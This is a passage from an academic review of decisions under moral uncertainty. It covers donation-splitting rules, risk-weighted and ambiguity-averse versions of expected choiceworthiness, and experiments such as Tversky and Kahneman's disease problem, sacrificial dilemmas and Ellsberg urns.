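| Bargaining, fallback is each view's worst result | 60 | 60 |
| Bargaining, fallback is no donation | 65 | 65 |
| "My favourite theory" | 100 | 100 |
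| Maximising expected choiceworthiness | 100 | 0 |

The doubling does not affect the bargaining rules' result, because multiplying one side's values by a constant does not change which option has the highest product. The rules therefore work without an exchange rate between moral views. They also limit the influence of views that Jane finds very unlikely but that put an enormous amount at stake. If she had credence 0.001 in a religion on which her money could save souls from hell, a proportional split would give that religion ten cents, while maximizing expected choiceworthiness might give it the whole $100.

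Newberry and Ord's parliament would give each moral view seats in proportion to Jane's credence in it. If 60 delegates favored deworming and 40 favored soup kitchens, a majority vote would send all the money to deworming, so the minority's influence depends on what it can trade.

Sometimes a trade between two moral views gives a result that is better on both. Suppose instead that Jane has credence 0.6 in total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people is good, and 0.4 in anti-natalism, on which creating people is gravely wrong. She can fund fertility treatment, contraception or malaria nets. Giving all her money to fertility treatment is worth 10 on total utilitarianism and −10 on anti-natalism. Giving it all to contraception is worth −10 on total utilitarianism and 10 on anti-natalism, and giving it all to nets is worth 3 on both.

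A 60/40 split between fertility treatment and contraception would be worth only 2 on the first view and −2 on the second, because most of the effects cancel out. Both representatives would gain by moving the money to nets. The proposal by Kaczmarek and colleagues then gives about $88 to nets and $12 to fertility treatment, which gets a small share because the utilitarian starts from a stronger position. Maximising expected choiceworthiness gives everything to nets, which total 3 against 2 for fertility treatment. If Jane's credence in total utilitarianism rose above 0.65, this method would give everything to fertility treatment.

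Many moral choices don't involve anything a person can divide. For such cases, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest a lottery in which each view's chance of deciding equals the person's credence in it. The views' representatives can strike deals before the draw. If they can't agree, someone with credence 0.1 that she should push a man in front of a trolley would have a one-in-ten chance of pushing him. Newberry and Ord object to making what is right depend on chance. Kaczmarek and colleagues also offer a version without the draw, in which the person does whatever the lottery would most probably have selected, so she would not push the man.

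A person can also compromise across several choices. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who is evenly split between a utilitarian view and a common-sense one. She must decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. The killing matters most on the common-sense view, and the donation matters most on the utilitarian view. Jenny can therefore compromise by refusing to kill and giving the money to reducing extinction risk. A researcher who saw only one of these choices would think she was following a single view.

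The war dilemma is a rough test of whether ordinary people follow any of these rules. Someone who applied proportional shares would go the same fraction of the way between the extremes however many soldiers each civilian's death would save. Bargaining gives the same result if each view's value changes steadily from one extreme to the other and its fallback is its worst outcome. Someone who followed expected choiceworthiness would switch from one extreme to the other at some threshold. The average answer instead moved gradually from one extreme towards the other. But an average can look gradual when some people always go halfway and others switch at different thresholds. Guzmán and colleagues have made their data public, so someone could count how many participants fit each pattern.

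### Other reasons to split a donation

Some large donors split their money on principle. Kaczmarek and colleagues cite Open Philanthropy, through which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna chose to give away their fortune. It divides its grants between several "worldviews" that differ on moral and factual questions. But its staff are professionals who know the philosophical debate. A donor with billions also has a reason to split that Jane lacks, because extra money may do less good as a cause receives more. Even someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness would then often fund several causes, though rarely in proportion to her credences.

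Jonathan Baron and Ewa Szymanska reported in 2011 that ordinary donors also tend to spread their donations over several charities, even when one would do more good with the money. In 2019, Sharps and Schroeder found a similar preference for spreading out help. Lucius Caviola and Joshua Greene later used this tendency by offering donors a split between their favourite charity and a highly effective one. These researchers were studying generosity and effectiveness, not doubt about values, so their findings don't show that people split because they are morally unsure.

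Another motive for splitting donations is "warm glow", the pleasure of having given. If a donor gets most of that pleasure from the first few dollars of a gift, two small gifts will please her more than one large one. She should be less keen to split if she is anonymously directing someone else's money. A donor may also split out of fairness, because she feels that everyone in need has a claim to something. She would then divide her money between two villages with the same need for malaria nets, even though moral doubt gives her no reason to do so. If she splits because of moral doubt, the share she gives to each cause should change when her confidence in each moral view changes.

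### Doubt or conviction

Even a donor who cares only about doing what is right might split her money because she is unsure which moral view is right, as Jane is, or because she is sure that a good person helps both her neighbours and distant strangers. Theisen points out that Guzmán and colleagues' study can't distinguish these motives. A participant who confidently chose a middle option might hold something like threshold deontology, the view that moral rules such as the ban on killing civilians apply until enough is at stake on the other side.

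An experiment could separate them by measuring credences and then changing them. Participants would first divide 100 points between three claims, according to how likely they found each:

- Money should go wherever it does the most good.
- People should help their own community first.
- Both matter, and a good donor gives to each.

Participants would also answer Theisen and Germar's questions about doubt over values, since some people may not think of moral claims as more or less likely to be true. Then they would anonymously divide $100 of the researchers' money between deworming and a local soup kitchen, which should reduce the influence of warm glow. Half would read a strong argument for the first claim, and the other half would read something unrelated. Finally, everyone would report their credences and divide another $100.

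Suppose two participants both give $60 to deworming at first. One has credence 0.6 in the first claim and 0.4 in the second, and the other is almost certain of the third. If the argument raises the first participant's credence in the first claim to 0.8 and she splits her money in proportion to her credences, she will now give $80. The second participant should still give about $60 if she remains convinced that both causes matter and her view of the right balance hasn't changed, so the researchers would also need to ask her about that balance. Participants who are in doubt but whose splits match their credences less closely might be choosing the middle out of risk aversion, because a split can't turn out very badly on either view.

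## Risk attitudes when moral value is at stake

A donor who is unsure which moral view is right, and splits her money between causes to be safe, is treating her choice as a gamble. Most research on risk concerns gambles with money, health or lives. People can be cautious about those gambles for several reasons, but only some of those reasons would also make them cautious about relying on a moral view.

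### Three kinds of caution

Suppose a rescue team can save 50 people for certain or take an even chance of saving 100 people or nobody. A leader who prefers to save the 50 shows risk aversion about outcomes, because the expected number of lives saved is the same either way.

A rescuer who saves 50 people for certain, rather than take a gamble that would save more on average but might save nobody, may be acting on a risk-averse moral view. On that view, a gamble is worth less than its expected value, perhaps because it is wrong to gamble with people's lives. But she could also believe that only the expected number of lives matters, and save the 50 because she couldn't bear to come back with nobody.

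Aversion to moral risk is reluctance to choose an option whose value depends on which moral view is right. It can arise even when the outcomes are certain. A diner who knows exactly what will happen if she orders the steak might still avoid it because she wants to be sure of doing something acceptable, even if ordering it has the higher expected choiceworthiness.

People can appear risk-averse without disliking risk. Jabarian points out that most people would take an enormous fortune over a coin toss for double or nothing, because the second fortune would add little to their lives. Similarly, the team leader might assign a moral value of 10 to saving 50 people and 15 to saving 100. The gamble is then worth 7.5 on average, so she can prefer to save the 50 even if she is neutral about risk. Jabarian therefore defines risk aversion in terms of moral value rather than lives or money.

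### A caution that both views share

Maximising expected choiceworthiness is usually considered risk-neutral. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision under normative uncertainty*, showed that when a person is unsure about both facts and values, the rule has several versions with different attitudes to risk. Jabarian's thesis, drawing on further work with Dietrich, illustrates the problem with a medical case.

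Ann has two grams of a medicine, just enough to cure her. Bob and Claire have the same disease but need only one gram each. A health official has three options:

- leave the medicine with Ann, which cures only her
- take it from her and give it to Bob and Claire, which cures them both
- leave it with Ann and give Bob a different drug, which will cure him but has an even chance of a terrible side effect

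The official has credence 0.5 in each of two views. On the welfare view, each cure is worth 2 and the side effect is worth −4. The property view uses the same values but subtracts another 4 if she takes Ann's medicine. Leaving the medicine with Ann is therefore worth 2 on both views. Taking it is worth 4 on the welfare view and 0 on the property view. On both views, the risky drug is worth 4 without the side effect and 0 with it.

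Both views are risk-averse. On each, an even chance of 4 or 0 is worth only 1, although its expected value is 2.

In the standard version of the rule, the official weights each view's assessment of an option, including any penalty for factual risk, by her credence in that view. The risky drug comes to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and taking Ann's medicine comes to 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2. But both options give her an even chance of 4 or 0 in moral value, and on both views such a chance is worth 1. The standard version penalizes the risk from the drug but not the equal risk from her moral doubt. She is therefore indifferent between taking the medicine and leaving it with Ann, which is certain to be worth 2.

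Jabarian argues that if every view a person takes seriously has the same attitude to risk, she should have that attitude to moral risk too. Dietrich and Jabarian's ex-ante version satisfies this principle. The official first combines her factual and moral doubts into a single gamble, listing the values an option might have and how likely each is. She then works out what that gamble is worth on each view and averages the results, weighting each by her credence in that view. Taking the medicine and giving the risky drug are the same gamble, so both are worth 1.

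In another version, called ex-post, the official works out what each possible outcome is worth on each view and averages these values, without a penalty for risk. In the reverse version, she applies the views' caution to moral risk but not to factual risk.

| Version | Risk it penalises | Leave the medicine | Take the medicine | Risky drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Factual | 2 | 2 | 1 |
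| Ex-post | None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ex-ante | Both | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse | Moral | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Jabarian objects to keeping the standard version and subtracting something whenever the views disagree, because each view's overall assessment contains too little information. Suppose another treatment has even chances of being worth 7 or 3 on the welfare view, and 3 or −1 on the property view. Because both views are cautious, its overall value might be 4 on the first and 0 on the second, the same as taking Ann's medicine. Any rule that uses only these assessments has to rank the two options equally. But the treatment could be worth as much as 7 or as little as −1, and its average is 3, compared with 2 for the medicine, so there is no obvious reason to rank them equally.

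If the views include different attitudes to risk, the ex-ante version averages those attitudes. For example, if the property view were risk-neutral, taking the medicine would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5.

A defender of the standard version could reply that the two risks differ, because the risky drug exposes Bob to danger, while taking Ann's medicine endangers nobody, since everyone knows who will be cured. How much risk a moral view allows with people's health may have no bearing on how to act when unsure whether the view is right. The answer to this objection depends on Jabarian's assumption that the final values already include everything that matters morally. If exposing Bob to danger is bad in itself, the drug should be worth less than 4 even when it goes well, so the two options would no longer be the same gamble. This seems right, but it is not clear that the value of a final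 result can reflect every objection to gambling with people.

The ex-ante version also needs a common scale for the two views, because it combines values from both in one gamble. Gracely denies that such a scale exists, and so would reject the calculation. A Paris School of Economics summary of the work describes the defence of this version as conditional.

All four versions agree if the person is certain that, on the correct view, a gamble is worth exactly its expected value. Most people have probably never considered whether it is.

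### When the safe option wins

In the ex-ante version, a person takes her caution about moral risk from the moral views themselves. She could also be cautious on her own account. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in the 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, proposed a formula for people who give extra weight to the worse results of a gamble. Buchak developed it for ordinary gambles, but it can be applied to moral views by treating credences as probabilities. List the values an option could have from worst to best as v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on. Its risk-weighted value is

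v₁ + r(p₂) × (v₂ − v₁) + r(p₃) × (v₃ − v₂) + … ,

where p₂ is the probability that the option is worth at least v₂, and p₃ the probability that it is worth at least v₃. The person starts from the worst result and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r of its probability. The function r describes her attitude to risk. It rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1.

If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², she is cautious and gives an even chance of an improvement a weight of only 0.25. An even chance of 4 or 0 is then worth 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 1, as it was on both views in the medical case. If r(p) is 0 for every probability below 1, she judges each option by its worst possible outcome.

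In the three-option example, the person has credence 0.6 in view 1 and 0.4 in view 2. Option B is worth 4 on view 1 and 8 on view 2, so the improvement from 4 to 8 has probability 0.4.

| Option | Expected choiceworthiness | Risk-weighted value if r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −10 + 0.36 × 20 = −2.8 |
| B | 5.6 | 4 + 0.16 × 4 = 4.64 |
| C | 5 | 5 |

C now beats B, which under expected choiceworthiness can happen only if A beats them both. This requires r(0.4) to be below 0.25, which is a fair amount of caution. With r(p) = p^1.5, B is still slightly ahead at 5.01.

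Her choice also depends on whether the caution about risk is her own or part of her moral views. If both views assess gambles with r(p) = p², B is worth 4.64 on the ex-ante version, and she chooses C. If view 1 is that cautious and view 2 is risk-neutral, B is worth 0.6 × 4.64 + 0.4 × 5.6 = 5.02, and she chooses B. If she instead applied Buchak's formula to reflect her own attitude to risk, she would choose C whatever the views implied about risk.

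Aversion to moral risk should produce a distinctive pattern of choices as credences change. Suppose her credence in view 1 rises from 0 to 1 and her risk function is r(p) = p². She will choose B until her credence reaches 0.5, then C until about 0.87, and then A. If she maximized expected choiceworthiness instead, she would switch straight from B to A. An experiment that measured credences could test whether people choose C at intermediate credences.

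### Gambles with lives

In the best-known experiment on gambling with lives, from 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked participants to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the first programme. Another group read the same outcomes described as deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the first programme.

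In 2014, the Many Labs project, led by Richard Klein, repeated the experiment in 36 samples and found the effect again at roughly half its original size. Researchers have disagreed about what causes it. David Mandel argued that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", and found no effect when the options said "exactly". Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson made the same change and still found the effect.

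These results concern risk aversion about outcomes. A risk-averse moral view can't easily explain them, since a view with a settled attitude to risk would favour the same programme under both descriptions. If moral doubt works similarly, a donor might be cautious when she thinks about how much good her gift would do on each view, and bolder when she thinks about how far it would fall short. This is speculative but would be easy to test.

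People also seem reluctant to cause a certain death even when refusing would lead to more deaths on average. Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, describe an earlier experiment by Shou and Song in which participants could save five people by an act that would certainly kill one. Most of those who were willing to act when the five would otherwise certainly die changed their minds when those five deaths became uncertain. They treated one certain death as worse than a 50 per cent chance of five deaths, which is 2.5 deaths on average. This resembles the preference for gambling that Tversky and Kahneman found when they described outcomes as deaths, and the drop in support that Ryazanov and colleagues found when a plan made bystanders' deaths certain. The choice is risk-seeking by the definition used here, although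 participants may simply have objected to killing someone without being sure that it was necessary.

Moral choices usually affect other people, so a person's caution with her own money may be a poor guide to how cautiously she makes them. A 2020 meta-analysis by Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu found that people take slightly more risk on average for others than for themselves, though some of the studies reviewed found the opposite. This difference concerns risky outcomes, so people who take more risk for others will not necessarily take more risk when deciding which moral view to act on.

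### What people take "will" to mean

In most sacrificial dilemmas, participants read that one person will die and five will live, so risk should not affect their answers. Shou and colleagues tested whether people believe these outcomes are certain. They gave 84 participants 18 dilemmas and asked which option was morally better, then how likely each outcome was. Only 14 per cent of answers gave the five a 100 per cent chance of surviving if the participant sacrificed the one, and 38 per cent gave the victim a 100 per cent chance of dying.

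On average, participants thought that diverting a trolley had an 84 per cent chance of saving the five, but that pushing a man in front of it had a 69 per cent chance. They were also more likely to favour a killing when they thought it would work and that the five would otherwise die. Different responses to the two trolley cases may therefore reflect different beliefs about the facts as well as different moral reactions.

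These doubts don't explain most of the reluctance to push the man. On average, participants thought he had an 86 per cent chance of dying if they pushed him and a 13 per cent chance if they didn't, and that the five had a 75 per cent chance of dying if they did nothing. If the five live or die together, pushing him leaves about 3.6 expected survivors out of six, and doing nothing leaves about 2.1. Only 24 per cent judged pushing him to be better. The rest may have been extremely risk-averse, but more likely they objected to the killing itself.

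In a second experiment, 272 participants read eight dilemmas. Half read that the outcomes "will" happen, and the other half read that they had a "100%" chance of happening. For four of the dilemmas, the table shows how many participants favoured the sacrifice.

| Dilemma | "Will" | "100%" |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 78% | 82% |
| Footbridge | 36% | 43% |
| Lifeboat | 71% | 81% |
| Burning building | 53% | 67% |

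Support for the sacrifice was significantly higher overall with "100%". This fits an earlier experiment by Kortenkamp and Moore, in which participants were less willing to approve of a sacrifice when its results "might" happen than when they "will". But risk aversion isn't needed to explain either result, because a sacrifice that is less likely to work saves fewer lives on average, so someone neutral towards risk should also find it less attractive. Shou and colleagues mention another possibility, that numbers encourage people to think more analytically.

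In the first experiment, Shou and colleagues measured attitudes to risk with a questionnaire about how likely participants were to do things such as cheat in an exam. Participants who were less likely to do such things gave more weight to the chance that the victim would die. Shou and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion. However, a person may refuse to cheat because she thinks it is wrong, not because she fears the consequences, so the questionnaire could be measuring respect for moral rules. In the second experiment, scores on the same questionnaire were not significantly related to participants' choices.

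Research with the CNI model has a similar difficulty. In Gawronski and Ng's hospital dilemma, the medicine is certain to kill the infected student, but taking her out of quarantine carries only "a considerable risk" of spreading the virus. They based the dilemma on Kent Brantly, an American doctor who caught Ebola in Liberia in 2014 and recovered after returning home despite fears of an outbreak. The uncertainty makes the dilemma more realistic, but it also means that attitudes to risk can affect the scores. A director who is very cautious about outbreaks might keep the student in quarantine even when the virus is mild. If she also refuses to give the student the fatal medicine, the model will record a general preference for inaction. Her answers reflect caution about outcomes, perhaps together with a moral view about endangering others, but they don't show how confident she is in that view.

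### Money and morals in the same survey

Jabarian's Normative Uncertainty Survey measured attitudes to both financial and moral gambles in a sample chosen to represent the US population. After attention checks, 1,393 people remained, though not everyone answered every part.

In one moral dilemma, a doctor chooses between three treatments for a patient who is going blind. The first will certainly give her a lifetime health score of 40. The second has an even chance of giving her 60 or 20, which also averages 40. The third will give her 100 or 10, but the chances are unknown. In another dilemma, a pension manager can raise clients' welfare by 3 per cent for certain, take an even chance of raising it by 6 or 1 per cent, or back an unknown company that will raise it by 20 per cent or not at all. A third dilemma is about rebuilding a public monument.

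Participants rated their willingness to take risks with money, chose between monetary lotteries, and decided how much of an imaginary 100 cents to bet. They had a two-in-three chance of losing the amount they bet and a one-in-three chance of winning two and a half times that amount. The average gain is a sixth of the amount bet, so a risk-neutral person would bet all 100 cents. Participants bet 53 cents on average.

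Jabarian combined the answers into profiles and compared them. The correlation between the economic and moral risk profiles was −0.08, so each accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in the other. A third profile, for social or "altruistic" risk, correlated at 0.46 with the economic profile and hardly at all with the moral one (−0.01).

The weak link between financial and moral risk aversion may reflect how they were measured, rather than a separate attitude to risk in moral matters. Self-rated willingness to take risks correlated at 0.47 with the size of the bet, but both correlated at only about 0.05 with the measure from the lotteries. If two tests of financial risk aversion can be almost unrelated, a weak link between financial and moral risk aversion isn't surprising. The moral dilemmas also mix known with unknown probabilities, which people may treat differently, and some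 people may not see a choice about pensions as a moral one.

All the moral dilemmas in the survey involve uncertain outcomes, so the answers are evidence about risk aversion over outcomes, and about risk-averse moral views if participants chose what they thought morality required. The survey also asked people how certain they were of their answers, and on average 55 per cent were not completely certain. This is closer to moral doubt, but people can be unsure of an answer without avoiding an option because its value depends on which moral view is right. Neither the survey nor the experiments above measure that avoidance.

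A survey could measure attitudes to moral risk by adding a choice with known results, such as whether to take Ann's medicine. Participants would rate how good each option is on each moral view and how likely each view is to be right. The researcher could then compare how much expected value they give up to avoid the moral risk in this choice with how much they give up to avoid the risk of a drug's side effects. People who give up the same amount in both cases treat moral and factual risk alike, as in the ex-ante version of the rule, while those who give up value only to avoid the side effects act in line with the standard version.

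## Ambiguity aversion in moral choices

A diner might say that eating meat is "probably fine" without being able to say whether she means a probability of 0.55 or 0.9. If she dislikes unknown probabilities, this vagueness could make her cautious even if she doesn't mind risks with known probabilities. Most of the evidence for ambiguity aversion comes from bets for money. The few moral experiments involve unknown chances of an outcome rather than vague credences in a moral view.

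### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg described the standard case in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and the bets below all pay the same prize.

| Bet | Wins on |
|---|---|
| I | Red |
| II | Black |
| III | Red or yellow |
| IV | Black or yellow |

People tend to prefer I to II and IV to III. Let q be the probability they give to black. Bet I wins with probability 1/3 and bet II with probability q, so anyone who prefers I should think q is below 1/3. Bet IV wins with probability 2/3 and bet III with probability 1 − q, so anyone who prefers IV should think q is above 1/3. No value of q fits both choices. In each pair, people have picked the bet whose odds they know.

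The same thing happens with two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with an unknown mix. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) points out that this suggests they give red a probability of one half in both. Yet many prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they choose. *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) cites a review of such experiments in which the median share of ambiguity-averse participants was 59 per cent.

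The pattern looks odder when both bets depend on the same draw, because exactly one of bets I and IV then wins, whatever colour is drawn, and the same is true of II and III. *On rereading Savage* (2021) argues that ambiguity aversion is clearly irrational in this case, but less obviously so when each bet has its own draw.

### A vague credence

In the three-option example, the person had credence 0.6 in view 1. Suppose she can say only that her credence lies between 0.4 and 0.8. The table shows the expected choiceworthiness of each option at three points in that range.

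| Option | Credence 0.4 | Credence 0.6 | Credence 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 6.4 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If she is extremely ambiguity-averse, she will judge each option by its lowest expected value in the range. That is −2 for A, 4.8 for B and 5 for C, so she chooses C. This differs from worst-case choice, which ignores credences. If she could narrow the range to between 0.5 and 0.7, B would be worth at least 5.2 and she would switch to it, while someone who went by the worst case would still choose C. She chooses C only if the range includes 0.75, the credence at which A and B are equally good.

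A milder rule, based on work by Leonid Hurwicz, also takes the highest expected value into account. It values an option at

α × (lowest expected value) + (1 − α) × (highest expected value),

where α is above 0.5 for an ambiguity-averse person. Option B is then worth 4.8α + 6.4(1 − α) = 6.4 − 1.6α, which is more than 5 unless α is above 0.875. With α at 0.6, B is worth 5.44 and she still chooses it. So a moderate dislike of ambiguity wouldn't explain a preference for C here.

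The comparison with urns is imperfect because someone could open Ellsberg's urn and count the balls, but nobody can similarly check how probable utilitarianism is. Perhaps every moral credence is ambiguous, but some seem firmer than others. A person who has argued about abortion for years may have a fairly settled credence of 0.6 in one view of it, but no idea what to think about the moral status of insects.

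### Sacrifices with uncertain results

In the best moral experiments on ambiguity so far, participants did not show the usual aversion. Song, Shou and colleagues (2023), in *Moral judgments under uncertainty*, asked American participants to rank three options in each of seven sacrificial dilemmas, such as diverting a trolley. The first option was to do nothing, in which case five people would certainly die. The second was to kill one person, in which case the five would still die with a stated probability, such as 20 per cent. The third was also to kill one person, but the probability was given as a range, such as 10 to 30 per cent. The midpoint of the range always matched the stated probability.

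Half of the descriptions gave the chance that the five would survive, and half gave the chance that they would die. The first study had 549 participants and used a 20 or 50 per cent chance of the five dying. The second had 355 participants and used an 80 per cent chance. The table gives the odds, calculated from the statistical models, that a participant preferred the range to the precise probability.

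| Study and condition | Odds of preferring the range |
|---|---|
| First study, chance of survival | 0.9 to 1 |
| First study, chance of death | 2.2 to 1 |
| Second study, chance of survival | 1.1 to 1 |
| Second study, chance of death | 10 to 1 |
| Second study, 20-point range | 0.8 to 1 |
| Second study, 40-point range | 13 to 1 |

The first two rows cover only 20-point ranges. When the chance of death was 50 per cent, participants in the first study also preferred the range overall, by about 1.6 to 1, and the width of the range made no reliable difference.

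The largest odds exaggerate how much participants agreed, because they describe a typical participant in a model where people vary a great deal. By a standard approximation, odds of 10 to 1 correspond to about three-quarters of all rankings, which is still a clear preference for ambiguity.

When the descriptions gave the chance of survival, participants were roughly indifferent. They had to rank the options, so indifference would have produced odds near 1 to 1. In the second study, the five had only a 20 per cent chance of surviving, so the result fits research on money, where people often show no ambiguity aversion about unlikely gains. The first study's result is harder to reconcile with that research, because the chance of survival was 50 or 80 per cent.

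Some studies have found that people prefer ambiguity when they stand to lose money, and others have found that they avoid it. Song and colleagues cite evidence that high stakes strengthen the preference for ambiguity when losses are fairly likely, which could explain the second study. Hope is another possible explanation. If the chance that the five will die is somewhere between 60 and 100 per cent, someone who has just decided to kill a person may hope that it is closer to 60. Song and colleagues also suggest that some people refuse to trade lives, which might make the answers noisier. But noise would pull the odds towards 1 to 1, so it can't explain the strong preference for ambiguity.

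Participants also preferred acting to doing nothing, even in the second study, where both led to five expected deaths. Killing one person and leaving the five with an 80 per cent chance of dying causes 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5 deaths on average. When participants were given a precise probability, the odds in favour of acting were still about 3.5 to 1. Song and colleagues call this a bias towards action, but participants could also have been unwilling to accept the certain death of all five.

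One result from the first study suggests ambiguity aversion. Participants who scored high on a questionnaire about black-and-white thinking were less inclined to choose the ambiguous sacrifice over doing nothing. The effect did not appear in the second study.

This evidence is indirect because participants were unsure only whether the five would die. If people treat vague moral credences similarly, they might not mind ambiguity when they think about how much good each option could do, but prefer it when every option seems wrong. Someone choosing between two ways of breaking a promise might then prefer the one whose wrongness she finds harder to estimate.

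### Giving to less certain charities

Ambiguity aversion might also steer donors towards charities with well-measured results. *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving* (Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes, 2022) tested this with a representative British sample of 1,506 people, of whom 1,245 passed the attention checks. The "sure-thing" charities provided deworming, bed nets or cash transfers. The "probabilistic" ones worked to prevent epidemics, nuclear war or disasters caused by AI.

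Participants earned 75 pence and could give any of it to one of two charities, one of each kind. Later they put a price on bets on two urns, one with known contents and one with unknown contents. Based on the difference between the two prices, 34 per cent were averse to ambiguity, 47 per cent were neutral and 19 per cent preferred it.

About 36 per cent of participants donated, and 85 per cent of the donors chose the sure-thing charity. But donors' attitudes to ambiguity did not predict which kind of charity they chose. A ten-pence difference between the prices of the two urns changed the estimated chance of choosing the probabilistic charity by only 3 percentage points, which was not significant. A Bayesian analysis favoured a model without ambiguity attitudes by about eight to one.

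Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes conclude that any effect is negligible, which is a little too strong. The tightest limit on the effect of ambiguity that their data met was 2.5 percentage points per penny, or 25 points for a ten-penny difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of a ten-penny difference runs from about 13 points in one direction to 7 in the other. The data rule out a large effect, but the main analysis, with 307 donors, could have missed a modest one.

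In a second test, each participant saw a single charity. Of those who saw a sure-thing charity, 36 per cent gave, compared with 23 per cent of those who saw a probabilistic one. Attitudes to ambiguity did not explain this difference either.

People may simply have thought that the sure-thing charities did more good. Donors who chose a probabilistic charity tended to rate it as having more impact (a correlation of 0.42), and a separate group of 101 people judged the probabilistic charities harder to quantify and also less likely to succeed. The study therefore can't separate a dislike of ambiguity from a preference for better odds. Attitudes to a 25-pence bet may also be a poor guide to charitable giving, though Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes cite earlier work by Vives and FeldmanHall in which attitudes to ambiguity predicted generosity in laboratory games. Some people may also use ambiguity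 as an excuse not to give, whether or not they dislike it.

The charities also raise different moral questions. A donor might choose bed nets over preventing nuclear war because she thinks she owes more to people who are suffering now. Nobody asked donors about this, so the evidence about moral uncertainty is again indirect.

### Caution on other people's behalf

People seem to dislike ambiguity about as much when they choose for one other person as when they choose for themselves. *PPE Research Group Explores Other-Regarding Preferences Under Ambiguity* (Kellogg Center for Philosophy, Politics, and Economics, 2020) reports this result from an experiment with 287 participants at Virginia Tech. When participants chose for several people, they tended to accept more ambiguity if it was spread more evenly among those people. Participants were unsure of the payoffs, but were not reported to be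 unsure about what was morally right.

Thomas Rowe, one of the experimenters, had already defended ambiguity aversion on moral grounds in *Egalitarianism under Severe Uncertainty* (2018), written with the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. The paper begins with the British government's decision in 2009 about whether to spend £1.2 billion preparing for a new strain of influenza. Rowe and Voorhoeve argue that someone making such a decision may, but need not, give extra weight to the less favourable probabilities.

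The case for allowing this caution starts from the claim that when the evidence supports only a range of probabilities, choosing a single figure would be arbitrary. Bradley makes a similar point in *Impartial Evaluation Under Ambiguity* about people who lack the evidence to assign precise probabilities. A decision-maker with such evidence is left with a range of expected values, and the evidence does not require her to give the highest and lowest equal weight.

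*The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* (Jabarian 2019) gives the example of Ann, who will go blind without treatment. Her lifetime well-being will be 50 if she goes blind and 80 if she is cured. A familiar treatment has an even chance of curing her, so its expected value is 65. A new treatment has between a 0.25 and a 0.75 chance of curing her, so its expected value lies between 57.5 and 72.5. If the lower value is given a weight (α) of 0.6, the new treatment is worth 0.6 × 57.5 + 0.4 × 72.5 = 63.5, which is 1.5 less than the familiar one. Rowe and Voorhoeve regard this loss as a burden on Ann, because ambiguity has made her prospects worse.

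Such burdens can be unfair. If Ann and another patient, Bea, both need treatment, Rowe and Voorhoeve would rather expose both to moderate ambiguity than give Bea known odds and leave Ann's completely unknown. The participants in Virginia seem to have felt similarly. But caution can also conflict with equality. Suppose one treatment will cure both patients or neither, and another will cure exactly one, with unknown probabilities in each case. Equality favours the first, since both patients will have the same outcome, while caution about the overall result favours the second, since the doctor knows that one person will recover.

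### Two draws from the same urn

Jabarian's objection uses a treatment with two doses. The doctor can choose medicine A, whose odds are known, or medicine B, whose odds are not, for each dose. Jabarian represents the doses as draws from two urns. One has equal numbers of red and black balls, and the other has an unknown mix. The doctor puts the first ball back before drawing again, and Ann recovers if the two balls match. (The medical story fits the urns badly, because two failed doses would also match.)

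Two draws from the known urn match with probability one half. If a share p of the balls in the unknown urn is red, two draws from it match with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2(p − ½)².

This is one half for a 50/50 mix and higher for any other. With 60 red and 40 black balls, it is 0.52. So the unknown urn can only improve Ann's chances. Jabarian argues that a theory that counts exposure to ambiguity as morally bad would still favour the doctor choosing the known urn.

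Rowe and Voorhoeve's rule doesn't have to give that advice. If the doctor applies it to the whole treatment, the lowest chance of recovery with the unknown urn is one half, the same as with the known urn, and the highest is 1. The unknown urn is therefore at least as good for every value of α. In a later paper, *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (2023), Jabarian and Lazarus likewise point out that nearly all existing models of ambiguity aversion require people to choose the unknown urn. The objection works only against a theory that treats ambiguity as bad in itself, not just because the unknown odds might be poor.

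In Jabarian's second version, the doctor chooses the second dose after seeing the result of the first, and the benefit of a cure depends on the medicines used.

| First draw, second draw | Chance of a match, seen from the start | Ann's well-being if cured |
|---|---|---|
| Known, known | ½ | 50 |
| Unknown, known | ½ | 60 |
| Known, unknown | ½ | 80 |
| Unknown, unknown | At least ½ | 80 |

Suppose the doctor doesn't look ahead, starts with the known urn because she dislikes ambiguity, and draws red. If a failed treatment is worth 0, a second draw from the known urn is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25. The unknown urn might contain no red balls or only red balls, so a draw from it is worth 80 × (1 − α). If α is above about 0.69, she chooses the known urn again and gets the worst plan in the table.

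If she does look ahead, she knows that she will avoid the unknown urn at the second step. Her best option is then to draw from the unknown urn first and the known one second, which gives Ann an even chance of 60 points of well-being. The reverse order also has an even chance of success, and a cure would then be worth 80 points. She gives up the extra 20 points because she can't trust herself to draw from the unknown urn second.

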